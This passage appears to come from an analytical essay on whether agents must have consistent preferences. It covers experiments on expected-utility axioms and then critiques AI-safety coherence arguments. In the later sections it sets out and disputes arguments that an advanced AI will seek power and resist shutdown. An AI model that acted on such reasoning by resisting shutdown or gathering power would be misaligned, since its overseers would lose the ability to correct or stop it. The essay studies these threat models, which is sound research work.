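Bayle and colleagues also explain violations of Independence as a rejection of the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck's data give this explanation little direct support, since participants dropped Independence in only 16 per cent of the cases where their choices conflicted with it.

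The questions may also explain why people corrected some violations more often than others. In two of the three tests of Transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the rest, so anyone who violated the axiom had probably slipped and could easily see the mistake. The questions for other axioms offered closer options, where a person might have had a reason for each answer. An experimenter would need equally difficult questions for each axiom to find out whether people respect some axioms more than others.

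### Counting the people who declined the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had accepted a rule and then broken it. Someone who declined the rule, broke it and was content with both decisions therefore had no chance to reconsider, although such a person is the clearest example of someone who rejects the rule.

Herweg and colleagues changed the design to include these people. They removed the control rules, which might have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. Everyone reviewed all their choices, including those that already fitted the axiom. The gambles also gave people a possible reason to violate the axioms, as in this example:

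| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the first is better by stochastic dominance. But in one case, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might choose the second. If we count regret as part of the outcome, as with some of Allais's choices, this person may not be violating any requirement of consistency.

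The main experiment had 237 participants at the University of Bonn. They accepted stochastic dominance 83 per cent of the time, transitivity 68 per cent, a broader version of consistency 54 per cent and branch independence 40 per cent.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and accepted the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and finally declined it. About 70 per cent of the violations that met either definition were intentional. The share was 45 per cent for stochastic dominance, 73 per cent for transitivity, 75 per cent for consistency and 91 per cent for branch independence. Fifty-five participants violated axioms only intentionally, 26 only by mistake and 26 never. More than half of the participants fitted none of these descriptions.

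These shares fall by about 30 percentage points if we count only people who accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. The intentional share drops from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity, and from 45 to 13 per cent for stochastic dominance. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from whom they count.

Both ways of counting can bias the result. Leaving out people who declined an axiom removes those most likely to disagree with it, but including them may treat a wish to choose for oneself as disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to have it applied for them. If that person then breaks the rule by accident and clicks through the review without changing anything, Herweg and colleagues count the violation as intentional.

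Herweg and colleagues reply that not everyone was clicking through without thinking, because in 29 per cent of the intentional cases people had changed their minds about the axiom. But in the other 71 per cent, they had declined it from the start.

A third version of Herweg and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt. It showed 112 people plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which hid the possible regret, so each test of consistency was the same pair of gambles shown twice. Of the violations the researchers could classify, 71 per cent still counted as intentional. It is hard to see what principle someone would defend by answering the same question in two ways. They may have liked both gambles about equally, or wanted some of each. Indifference breaks none of the four axioms, so the intentional group probably includes people who don't disagree with the axioms.

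The case of branch independence is more convincing. Most participants declined it even without hearing an argument against it, and people in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment often kept violating it, or started to, after hearing arguments.

### Pressure, trust and understanding

The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck's method for making the axioms look attractive without offering any reason to reject them. Their own method, as Herweg and colleagues describe it, mentioned no axioms. People chose between gambles presented in a simple form and in a compound form, where one gamble leads to another. They then saw the two forms together and could revise their answers. On average, the revisions brought their choices closer to satisfying the Independence axiom.

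This result is harder to attribute to deference, because the participants had no rule to defer to. They could still have felt pressure to look consistent once they saw that their answers differed. An experimenter could measure that pressure by also inviting people to revise answers that already agree. Herweg and colleagues included such answers in their review, but they grouped several choices together, so people still saw any conflicts alongside them.

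People may also let someone else choose because they trust the result, whatever they think of the rule behind it. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in Interactions with AI Systems* describes an experiment in which people could delegate choices between lotteries to an algorithm. Most were happy to use one that maximised expected winnings. Clearly fewer used one that tried to follow the preferences their past choices suggested, while avoiding obviously bad options. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference.

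The money-maximising algorithm satisfies all four axioms, but so would an algorithm that was very cautious about risk. People may have favoured the money-maximising algorithm because they wanted higher average winnings or trusted a method that is easy to understand. Still, the experiment suggests that many people don't regard their own past choices as the best guide to what they should do, which is compatible with their seeing some of those choices as mistakes.

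In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested whether misunderstanding explains violations of Independence. Their experiments, with more than 4,000 people, included the common-ratio effect, in which people switch to riskier gambles when all the chances of winning shrink. They checked whether participants understood the options and found that misunderstanding didn't account for the effect.

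They also set tasks that resembled the gambles but involved no risk, so one answer was objectively best. Their checks missed a substantial share of the wrong answers. People can evidently understand what each option offers and still fail to pick the one they would want, and this may also be true of some people who show the common-ratio effect.

Other researchers had found that people make similar choices in risk-free tasks and in real gambles, and took this as a sign that both sets of choices were errors. Bernheim and colleagues found that many people had not noticed that the risk-free tasks had no risk. Among those who had, the common-ratio effect was much weaker in those tasks but remained strong in real gambles. This makes it more likely that at least some violations of Independence express what people want when they face risk.

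Asking people how confident they are in their choices doesn't show which inconsistencies they regard as mistakes. Participants often reported low confidence because they didn't know whether a gamble would pay off, or because they liked both options about equally. Neither is a reason to think they chose badly.

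## What consistency does and does not imply about having a goal

Some people understand that their choices conflict and still don't change them. Several writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to have few such conflicts, and have used coherence arguments to predict what those systems will do. Bales calls the reasoning surprisingly simple, given how hard it is to make confident claims about machines that nobody has built.

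The argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. If we combine the versions given by AI Impacts, a research group, and Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the whole argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
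2. A sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So it will act as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is pursuing a goal.
5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and with nobody able to switch the agent off.
6. So a sufficiently advanced AI will seek power and resist shutdown.

AI Impacts' version of the argument allows for inconsistencies that would take more resources to remove than they waste. AI Impacts expects these to be too subtle for people to anticipate, because if people could spot a very wasteful mistake in a system much cleverer than they are, the system could presumably spot it too.

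### What the theorems prove

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* supports the claim about dominated strategies with the example of agents with cyclic preferences, which waste money as the job candidate did. It suggests that a theorem should generalise this example by showing that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following dominated strategies. It describes coherence theorems as, broadly speaking, theorems of this sort.

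Thornley looked up the theorems that writers had cited and found that none of them proves the claim.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The four axioms, with probabilities given | Expected utility represents the agent's preferences |
| Savage | A longer list of axioms, with no probabilities given | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
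| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms about preferences between propositions | A similar representation |
| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | The beliefs have the structure of probabilities |
| Dutch book | The agent bets at odds that match its beliefs | A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss exactly when its beliefs break certain rules |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities |

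The first three theorems show that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a certain representation. They don't involve dominated strategies, and they don't show what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. Cox's theorem doesn't involve preferences.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether or not it rains.

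A related argument concerns learning. Suppose someone thinks that a cloudy morning and a clear one are equally likely, and is 60 per cent confident of rain if the morning is cloudy. But when they see clouds, their confidence in rain will be only 40 per cent. The night before, a bookmaker sells them two tickets. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains, with a refund if the morning is clear. The second costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if the morning is cloudy. On a clear morning they lose 5 cents. On a cloudy one they make 5 cents on the second ticket but sell the first back for 40 cents, so they lose 15 cents overall.

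Both arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs. The job candidate in 1955 could have had flawless probabilities and still paid the dean, because the candidate's preferences were cyclic.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a walker scores three ways of dressing for the weather:

| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Raincoat | 3 | 6 |
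| Neither | 0 | 10 |

The raincoat beats the umbrella on dry days and beats taking neither on wet days. But tossing a coin between the umbrella and neither scores 4 on average when it's wet and 7 when it's dry, which beats the raincoat in both kinds of weather. The raincoat also never has the highest expected score. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 3/7, and taking neither is best if it is below. By the theorem, these two tests always agree, because a policy is undominated if and only if it is the best one for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a nonzero chance.

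The theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but the walker had the scores from the start. Someone with a preferential gap between staying dry and travelling light couldn't fill in the table of scores, so the theorem can't show that such a person follows dominated strategies.

Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks Completeness and Continuity, and so treats any transitive ranking as if it compared every pair of options. Thornley doubts that Gustafsson's later money pumps close the gap, mainly because agents with incomplete preferences could avoid them by following a policy that Thornley proposes.

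Some readers thought Thornley's title was too strong. One wrote that they would never define "coherence theorem" as he does and couldn't find his definition anywhere else. Thornley replied that he was following earlier authors, and that the definition doesn't matter because the premise about dominated strategies is false whatever we call the theorems. He doesn't object to saying that some theorems are relevant to whether agents are coherent, so the disagreement about the title is mostly about terminology. The same reader made a fairer challenge by asking for a concrete example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on it, and his later design for agents that don't resist shutdown is one attempt at an example.

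### A theorem about where a robot ends up

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result about an agent that moves through a series of states. The agent always knows which state it is in, each move has only one possible result, and only the final state has value. The theorem involves no trades or exploiters.

Suppose a robot can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach room A or room B from either. It goes to A whenever it enters by the front and to B whenever it enters by the side. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of the rooms, its choice at the front door is optimal only if v(A) ≥ v(B), and its choice at the side door is optimal only if v(B) ≥ v(A). Both choices are therefore optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable, which means that it makes no difference where the robot ends up, since the building has no other rooms.

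If we add a room C, which the robot could reach from either door but never enters, its behaviour is optimal when A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth 0. By the theorem, some set of values that aren't all equal will fit a policy unless a chain of conflicting choices links every final state. No such values fit a robot that could go to any room at any time but always stays where it is, because it stays in A when it could have B and in B when it could have A, and does the same for every other pair of rooms.

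For longer routes, we work backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the value of the best final state the robot can still reach from place s at time t. Then

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1)

where s′ ranges over the places it can go next. A corridor is worth as much as the best room it leads to. If the robot takes the east corridor from the front door and the west corridor from the side door, and ends up in A and B respectively, A and B must again be equally valuable.

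Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to answer the complaint that real agents rarely meet anyone who tries to exploit them, because the robot's two choices conflict even though it is alone in the building. The result also allows for small mistakes. If each choice comes within ε of the best available, the conflict shows that v(A) and v(B) differ by at most ε. But Wentworth and Lorell warn that the proof fails if the robot is unsure which state it is in.

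A commenter objected that the theorem starts with values for outcomes, when the hard part is deriving those values from preferences. Thornley's example of an ice cream customer shows why this matters. No assignment of utilities fits the customer's choices. Under the theorem, all three flavours have the same value, although the customer prefers mint with chips to plain mint. But the customer never leaves with a flavour they like less than another one on offer, so they haven't done badly by their own standards.

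### The robot that only twitches

Even an AI that acts as if it maximises expected utility might not be goal-directed, in the sense of acting to bring about certain outcomes across many different circumstances. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this with a robot that only twitches. If we assign utility 1 to the exact history the robot produces and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises utility perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank the history it produced above all others.

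Shah's robot is different from one whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. Suppose a robot's battery will last for three steps, but pressing a button would extend this to ten. A robot with that goal would use the first step to press the button, because it could then twitch nine times instead of three, and it might go on to guard its power supply. Shah's robot would twitch three times and stop, so the utility function that fits it ranks that outcome above all others.

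Shah wrote the robot's utility function as U(h, a), which equals 1 if the robot's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. This works if the robot runs forever. If its actions can affect how long it runs, we have to add that a single departure from the policy reduces its utility to 0 at every later step. Otherwise the robot could gain by departing from the policy once to run for longer.

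The four axioms permit all this. When the outcomes are whole histories and nothing is uncertain, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking, and a ranking with one history at the top is consistent. Shah adds that if advanced AI would be dangerous in a world with uncertainty, it presumably would be in one without it too. Without uncertainty, the theorem would imply only that the AI's preferences are transitive, which is a very weak reason to predict that it will take over.

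One reviewer replied that Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who claimed only that if an agent has goals, expected utility is the right mathematical model of it. Shah accepts that claim. He also thinks the systems people build will probably be goal-directed, but because of how people design and train them. He objects to using a theorem to infer that an intelligent agent has goals, and his robot is enough to refute that inference.

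### Counting only results

The obvious fix is to stop treating every history as a different outcome. In the example of the robot with two doors, if "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, we can assign utility 1 to "A by the front door" and "B by the side door" and 0 to the rest, which makes the robot's conflicting choices optimal. The choices conflict only if it doesn't matter which door the robot used.

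Wentworth and Lorell say that coherence concerns whether a system maximises utility over some specific kind of thing, such as the state of the world long after the decision. They compare this with electric fields. The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, we can explain any behaviour by attaching rewards to each step, but an agent that makes long-term plans has to satisfy constraints between its decisions and the things it cares about.

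This restriction is hard to state precisely. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of someone who never wants to use their little finger. In principle, this preference is equivalent to an absurdly complicated one about the positions and speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050, since each movement leaves some trace. Byrnes regards this as a technicality, because nobody could measure the difference. In practice, an agent can reach the same future in many ways. If it cares only what a ledger of its actions will contain in 2050, it can do as it likes for years and then break in and change the entries. If nobody could ever alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that the agent really cares about its conduct along the way.

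Byrnes also found a case where the toy theorem is trivial even with the restriction. If the robot always starts in the same place, and no two routes lead to the same room, then every route is the best way to reach the room it leads to.

A rule that only final states count would also exclude preferences that seem sensible. The mother in Machina's example cares how Abigail got the treat, and people who keep promises care about what happened earlier. Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart allows these preferences, but it doesn't imply that a rational agent must care about the distant future.

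Another version of the restriction is to choose a resource, such as money or energy, and assume that the agent values it only as a means to other things. An agent that could have reached the same state using less of the resource has then wasted some of it. Wentworth expects this approach to yield real predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. Shah agrees that the assumption is often easy to justify for a particular system, but denies that we can justify it when all we know is that a system is intelligent.

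Yudkowsky answers that if developers reward an AI for later results, training will remove strategies that go in circles, along with any preference for going in circles. This is a good reason, and probably the best one, to expect some systems to care about results. But it depends on what developers reward and on whether the AI comes to want what its training rewarded, rather than on the theorems.

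Byrnes strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. He thinks the argument depends mostly on this premise and that people should argue for it openly. He imagines a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers, such as 67. Anyone could easily profit from them, but the teenagers would be getting what they wanted. Another commenter pointed out that they would soon run out of money and leave the market to more careful traders. That is a claim about who lasts in a market, and the teenagers' preferences could still be as consistent as anyone's.

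### Choosing the simplest description

Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it doesn't explain why people describe some things as having goals. We say that a chess program is trying to win because this is a good way to predict its moves. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a short program that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the entire world and works out which movement leads to the one history with utility 1. The second program would be far longer and would predict nothing more. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility.

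Requiring the utility function to be simple excludes the twitching robot. Requiring simple behaviour would not exclude it, since few things behave more simply than the robot. But the utility function that fits the robot is complicated, because it has to describe everything the robot will ever do.

Fernandez also has a looser version of the test, which asks whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way for a particular person to predict it. Shah replies that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that they want things, and this gives them no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Fernandez answers that mice also have goals and aren't dangerous, because danger depends on how good a system is at achieving its goals. That seems right, but it means that passing the test is only weak evidence of risk by itself.

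The stricter version avoids the problem with laptops but is hard to use. Another commenter noted that to check whether a proposed AI fits the description, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could probably answer the questions we cared about, such as whether it will deceive us, without mentioning goals.

### Choices the agent never faces

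Shah's construction looks most like a trick when we have only a single history. Wentworth objects that engineers can usually find out what a system would have done in other situations, for example by running it again with different inputs. A robot that enters by the front door and goes to room A has done nothing inconsistent. We find a conflict only when we learn that it would have gone to room B if it had entered from the side.

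But knowing what the robot would have chosen in other situations helps only if we also assume that some differences between histories don't matter. Shah's function U(h, a) already covers every history the robot might have had, including those that never happen. If outcomes include how the agent reached them, two different situations never offer the same pair of outcomes, so no set of choices can conflict.

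Shah concedes that the claim about expected utility has content once we know what a system would do in other situations. But he asks how anyone could know this about an AI that doesn't exist yet, when all we know about it is that it is intelligent. Wentworth's reply is strong for a system that engineers can test, but it gives little support to a general argument about all advanced AI.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks these repairs leave a deeper problem. He argues that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent, with a real brain or neural network, to be a coherent maximiser. He compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Although health points are related to health, it doesn't follow that people have them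 or that the theorems apply to people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, replied that if similar arguments showed that doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first, this would be a major advance, even if nobody could define "damage" exactly. Ngo agreed that the idea might help with such decisions but said it would be useless for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. He suspects that utility is equally unhelpful to AI designers, because they need to know how concepts, instincts and desires work together. The comparison suggests that a designer can't learn from an agent's utility whether anything inside the agent deserves to be called a goal, though it doesn't show that utility is a bad summary of what the agent does.

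Katja Grace gives Shah a different answer. She argues that agents which already have goals of some kind are under pressure to become more coherent. Her claim is about how these agents change, so Shah's robot, which starts with no goals, is not a counterexample.

### From having a goal to seeking power

The twitching robot has no use for power, because no resource could improve on the one history it ranks highest. Most things we would naturally call goals are easier to achieve with more money, time or influence. But Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

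Gallow's agent with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. When there are more options or several choices in a row, it leans towards options that leave less to chance and those that may lead to more choices later, in addition to its bias towards keeping its desires.

This isn't the same as trying to survive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Most possible plans begin with roulette. If all we know is that the agent's desires are random, and it picks a whole plan and sticks to it, it is therefore more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

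Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that a catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Many agents might want some power but stop well short of this. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

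He then examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They consider every way of shuffling an agent's rewards among the states it could be in. Roughly, they prove that at least as many of these arrangements favour keeping options open as favour closing them off. An agent stays in one state for ever once it is shut down, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad objects that designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. By the same counting method, most arrangements of rewards would lead the agent into Dreamland. Turner and colleagues could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are all much alike. But then the number of available states isn't a good guide to what a clever agent will do, and the shutdown argument relied on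 that number.

An agent also acts on its actual rewards, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he listed many more crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling the values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and he expects that an AI's training won't either.

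This is a good objection to predicting what an AI will do by counting possible goals, but it is less reassuring about the goals that training will produce. Thorstad's optimism rests partly on a conversation with GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would behave after long training to get results.

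## Whether inconsistent agents tend to become consistent

Coherence arguments may help predict what happens to an agent that already has goals and pursues them inconsistently, though they can't show that an intelligent agent has goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that such an agent is under pressure to become more consistent, and that this will usually make it more goal-directed. The agent might notice that it is wasting resources and reform itself, its makers might fix it, or more consistent rivals might outcompete it.

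### Conflict on the inside

Shah's example of a twitching robot showed that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that an agent whose behaviour looks consistent can still be in conflict internally. She imagines an assistant program that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. The program may have preferred exactly this series of deals. But if it actually chooses by weighing money against gym access, and weighs them differently each time, its preference for money gives it a reason to change.

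She also compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car is likely to drive off, once its couple settle their argument.

Grace expects an agent that becomes consistent to want much the same things as before. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more probably settle on about twelve than come to want some elaborate sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and pursue its goals more effectively.

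Shah agreed that this argument makes sense, since he had objected only to inferring goals from intelligence. He doubted, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. He and Grace both thought that the pressure to become consistent probably disappears for an agent with no goals, and neither claimed to know how strong it is for agents that have them. Grace noted that the pressure hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. A commenter suggested that an agent which keeps losing money on one kind of trade may find it easier to block that trade than to reorganise its preferences.

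### Why the agent should mind losing

Grace has also raised a puzzle about her own argument. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It is willing to sell an apple for $1 and buy one back for $2, which leaves it a dollar poorer. It is equally willing to do the reverse and end up a dollar richer.

The agent can combine these trades to get from any holding of apples and dollars to any other without making a swap it minds. For example, it can sell one apple for $2, buy two apples at $1 each, and then do the same with both of those to get four. In general, to gain a apples and d dollars, it sells a + d apples at $2 and −2a − d apples at $1, where a negative number means buying. The inconsistency also affects other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, it is worth both one apple and two.

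The agent therefore has two conflicting views of losing the dollar. It prefers keeping the dollar to losing it, but it lost the dollar through trades that it considered fine. Grace asks why the first view should take priority, since the agent seems to have as much reason to make its preferences less consistent as to make them more consistent.

Part of the puzzle goes away if we don't assume that the agent's preferences are transitive. An agent that is indifferent at every step from one apple to four may still prefer four to one when offered the choice directly. But it has to decide whether to trust that direct comparison or the trades, and consistency alone doesn't determine which to give up.

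Whether an inconsistent agent becomes consistent could depend on its preferences about its own preferences. Some people, such as those who revise their choices after reflection, seem to want their preferences to fit together. Others may be less sure about the price of an apple than they are that more money is better than less. An agent with neither attitude may have no reason of its own to become consistent, and Grace allows that an inconsistent agent might not want to.

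An agent might change even if it has no reason of its own to. An owner who won't pay $13 for a red ball has a reason to fix a program that pays $15 for one on Tuesdays, even if the program's preferences are consistent. Competition can also drive out agents that keep trading at a loss, like the teenagers in the pretend stock market. The remaining agents are then more consistent on average, although none of them has changed.

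Training could also make agents more consistent. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which gives each answer a score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the standard kind can't represent cyclic preferences. If the first answer scores higher than the second and the second higher than the third, the first must score higher than the third. The rewards are therefore transitive even if the human judgements behind them are not. But a consistent ranking of answers to one question doesn't guarantee that a model's choices will be consistent across different questions.

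### Learning from losses

Some people choose a safer bet but price a riskier one higher, an inconsistency called preference reversal. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put participants who did this through cycles of trades that lost them money. The number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups that went through at most two cycles, and from 55 to 1 after three cycles in a group with no limit.

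Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that reversals fell from 33 per cent of cases to below 5 per cent after nine rounds. The effect carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly because people lowered their prices for the riskier option. In a 2007 study by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still showed reversals after three rounds, and explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects to real losses. In an earlier experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, the average cost of a reversal fell by 39 per cent, but reversals didn't become less common.

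In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from these experiments. Outside the laboratory, people rarely meet an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick, and they can protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring strangers who make offers at the door.

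They therefore had 175 students trade bets in auctions not designed to exploit them. The safer bet gave an 81 per cent chance of £4 and the riskier one a 19 per cent chance of £18. Students bought and sold each bet over six rounds, in groups of five or seven, and then chose between the two.

| | Chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher |
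|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

Reversals were as common at the end as at the beginning, but the auctions reduced another inconsistency, people's tendency to ask more for a bet than they would pay for it. By the sixth round, market prices in the buying and selling auctions no longer differed reliably, although individual students still asked more than they bid.

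An auction corrects only mistakes that lead to a bad trade or a missed one. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to you and the market price is £4. If you ask for £6, you miss a sale that would have gained you £1. If you ask for £3.50, you still sell at £4 and learn nothing from your mistake.

Some apparent learning may just be imitation. In 1996, Cox and Grether found that the usual pattern of reversals disappeared over five rounds of auctions in which the second-lowest asking price set the market price. Loomes and colleagues point out that the participants were moving their prices towards earlier market prices. Because these were lower than most people's asking prices, following them would reduce the inflated prices of risky bets even if nobody had become more consistent. To avoid this bias, they set the market price at the middle asking price.

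Years of experience don't remove every inconsistency. John List found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders of sports cards. But he also found that professional dealers sometimes valued a bundle of goods below a part of it, an inconsistency called the "more is less" effect.

### When inconsistency is cheap

People can learn from losses only if their inconsistencies cause noticeable ones. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), looked for evidence of such losses. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, but none documented anyone being continually exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options. In 1,036 articles on preference reversals, the only tests for losses were the four experiments on losing trades described above. When they asked roughly 1,000 researchers for examples,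 the researchers suggested ten studies, only one of which merited a closer look.

They argue that consistency can even be unrelated to good judgement. Someone who gives a 99 per cent chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it does has consistent beliefs, but acting on them could kill people. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about prostate cancer screening, and found no correlation between how consistent their estimates were and how accurate they were.

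Another example, from work by Houston, McNamara and Steer, is a foraging animal that benefits from cyclic choices. The animal uses one unit of energy per time step and starves if its reserves reach zero.

| Patch | Chance of finding two units | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38 units out of a possible 40, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if the animal will face the same pair of patches again, even though C is at least as good as B in every way. When the alternative to A is C, the animal can safely feed at A until its reserves run low, but B refills them so slowly that the animal must switch to it earlier. If the outcome includes which patches will be available later, the animal's preferences contain no cycle. The example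 is therefore better evidence against describing the options so crudely than in favour of inconsistency.

Arkes and colleagues stress that the lack of evidence that inconsistency causes losses doesn't show that it causes none, since hardly anyone had looked. Where experimenters did make inconsistency lead to losses, most participants soon became more consistent, as we would expect from Grace's argument. The pressure to become consistent seems to be strong when losses are large and easy to trace, but weak when they are as small as those of American grocery shoppers, whose money pump index is roughly 6 per cent.

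### Two consistent agents from one person

Even a strong pressure wouldn't determine what an agent ends up wanting. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes a person who receives long-term rewards L and short-term rewards S. On day t, the person values the future at

Rₜ = Σ (γₗ^τ Lₜ₊τ + γₛ^τ Sₜ₊τ)

where τ is the number of days ahead and the sum runs over all future days. The discount factor γₛ is smaller than γₗ, so short-term rewards fade faster with distance.

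Suppose γₗ is 0.9 and γₛ is 0.5, and the person can spend each day either on work worth 6 long-term points or on a treat worth 10 short-term points. Today, the treat is worth more, 10 points to 6. Viewed from today, work tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points and a treat tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the person prefers work for tomorrow. The ratio of work's value to the treat's is even higher for later days. The person therefore always plans to start work tomorrow, but takes another treat when tomorrow comes.

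One way to make this person consistent is to freeze today's values. The new agent takes a treat today and works every day after that. Ten days from now, it would still judge a treat by today's standard, so it would choose the treat only if it were worth about (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ = 357 times as many points as the work. Freezing therefore almost eliminates treats, one of the two things the person cared about.

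Another way is to use the same discount factor for both rewards. With a factor of 0.9, the values of a treat and work on any future day are in the ratio 10 to 6, so this agent takes a treat every day and plans to continue. Both agents are consistent and came from the same person, but they make different choices every day after the first.

If both factors are 0.5, the agent also prefers treats, but will give up much more of the future to get something now. Freezing the values tomorrow instead of today allows one more treat. Armstrong also suggests starting from how people see themselves. Someone who considers treats a harmless quirk might want an agent that takes them about as often as they do now but plans better, while someone who considers them a sin might prefer the frozen agent.

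Commenting on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that freezing one's current values is correct by definition, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser protects its goal. This explains what the person would choose today. But tomorrow the same person would freeze different values, so which values get frozen depends on when the person first gets to choose.

Both agents avoid money pumps because each has a single fixed set of values, so money pumps give no reason to prefer one over the other. An employer would choose the frozen agent, which works, and a company selling treats would choose the other. The person might decide by a second-order preference about which kind of life to lead, if they have one that doesn't change from day to day. Armstrong's model also counts against Grace's expectation that reform leaves an agent much as it was, because the frozen agent gives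 up nearly all its treats and the other gives up every plan to work.

### Preferences in language models

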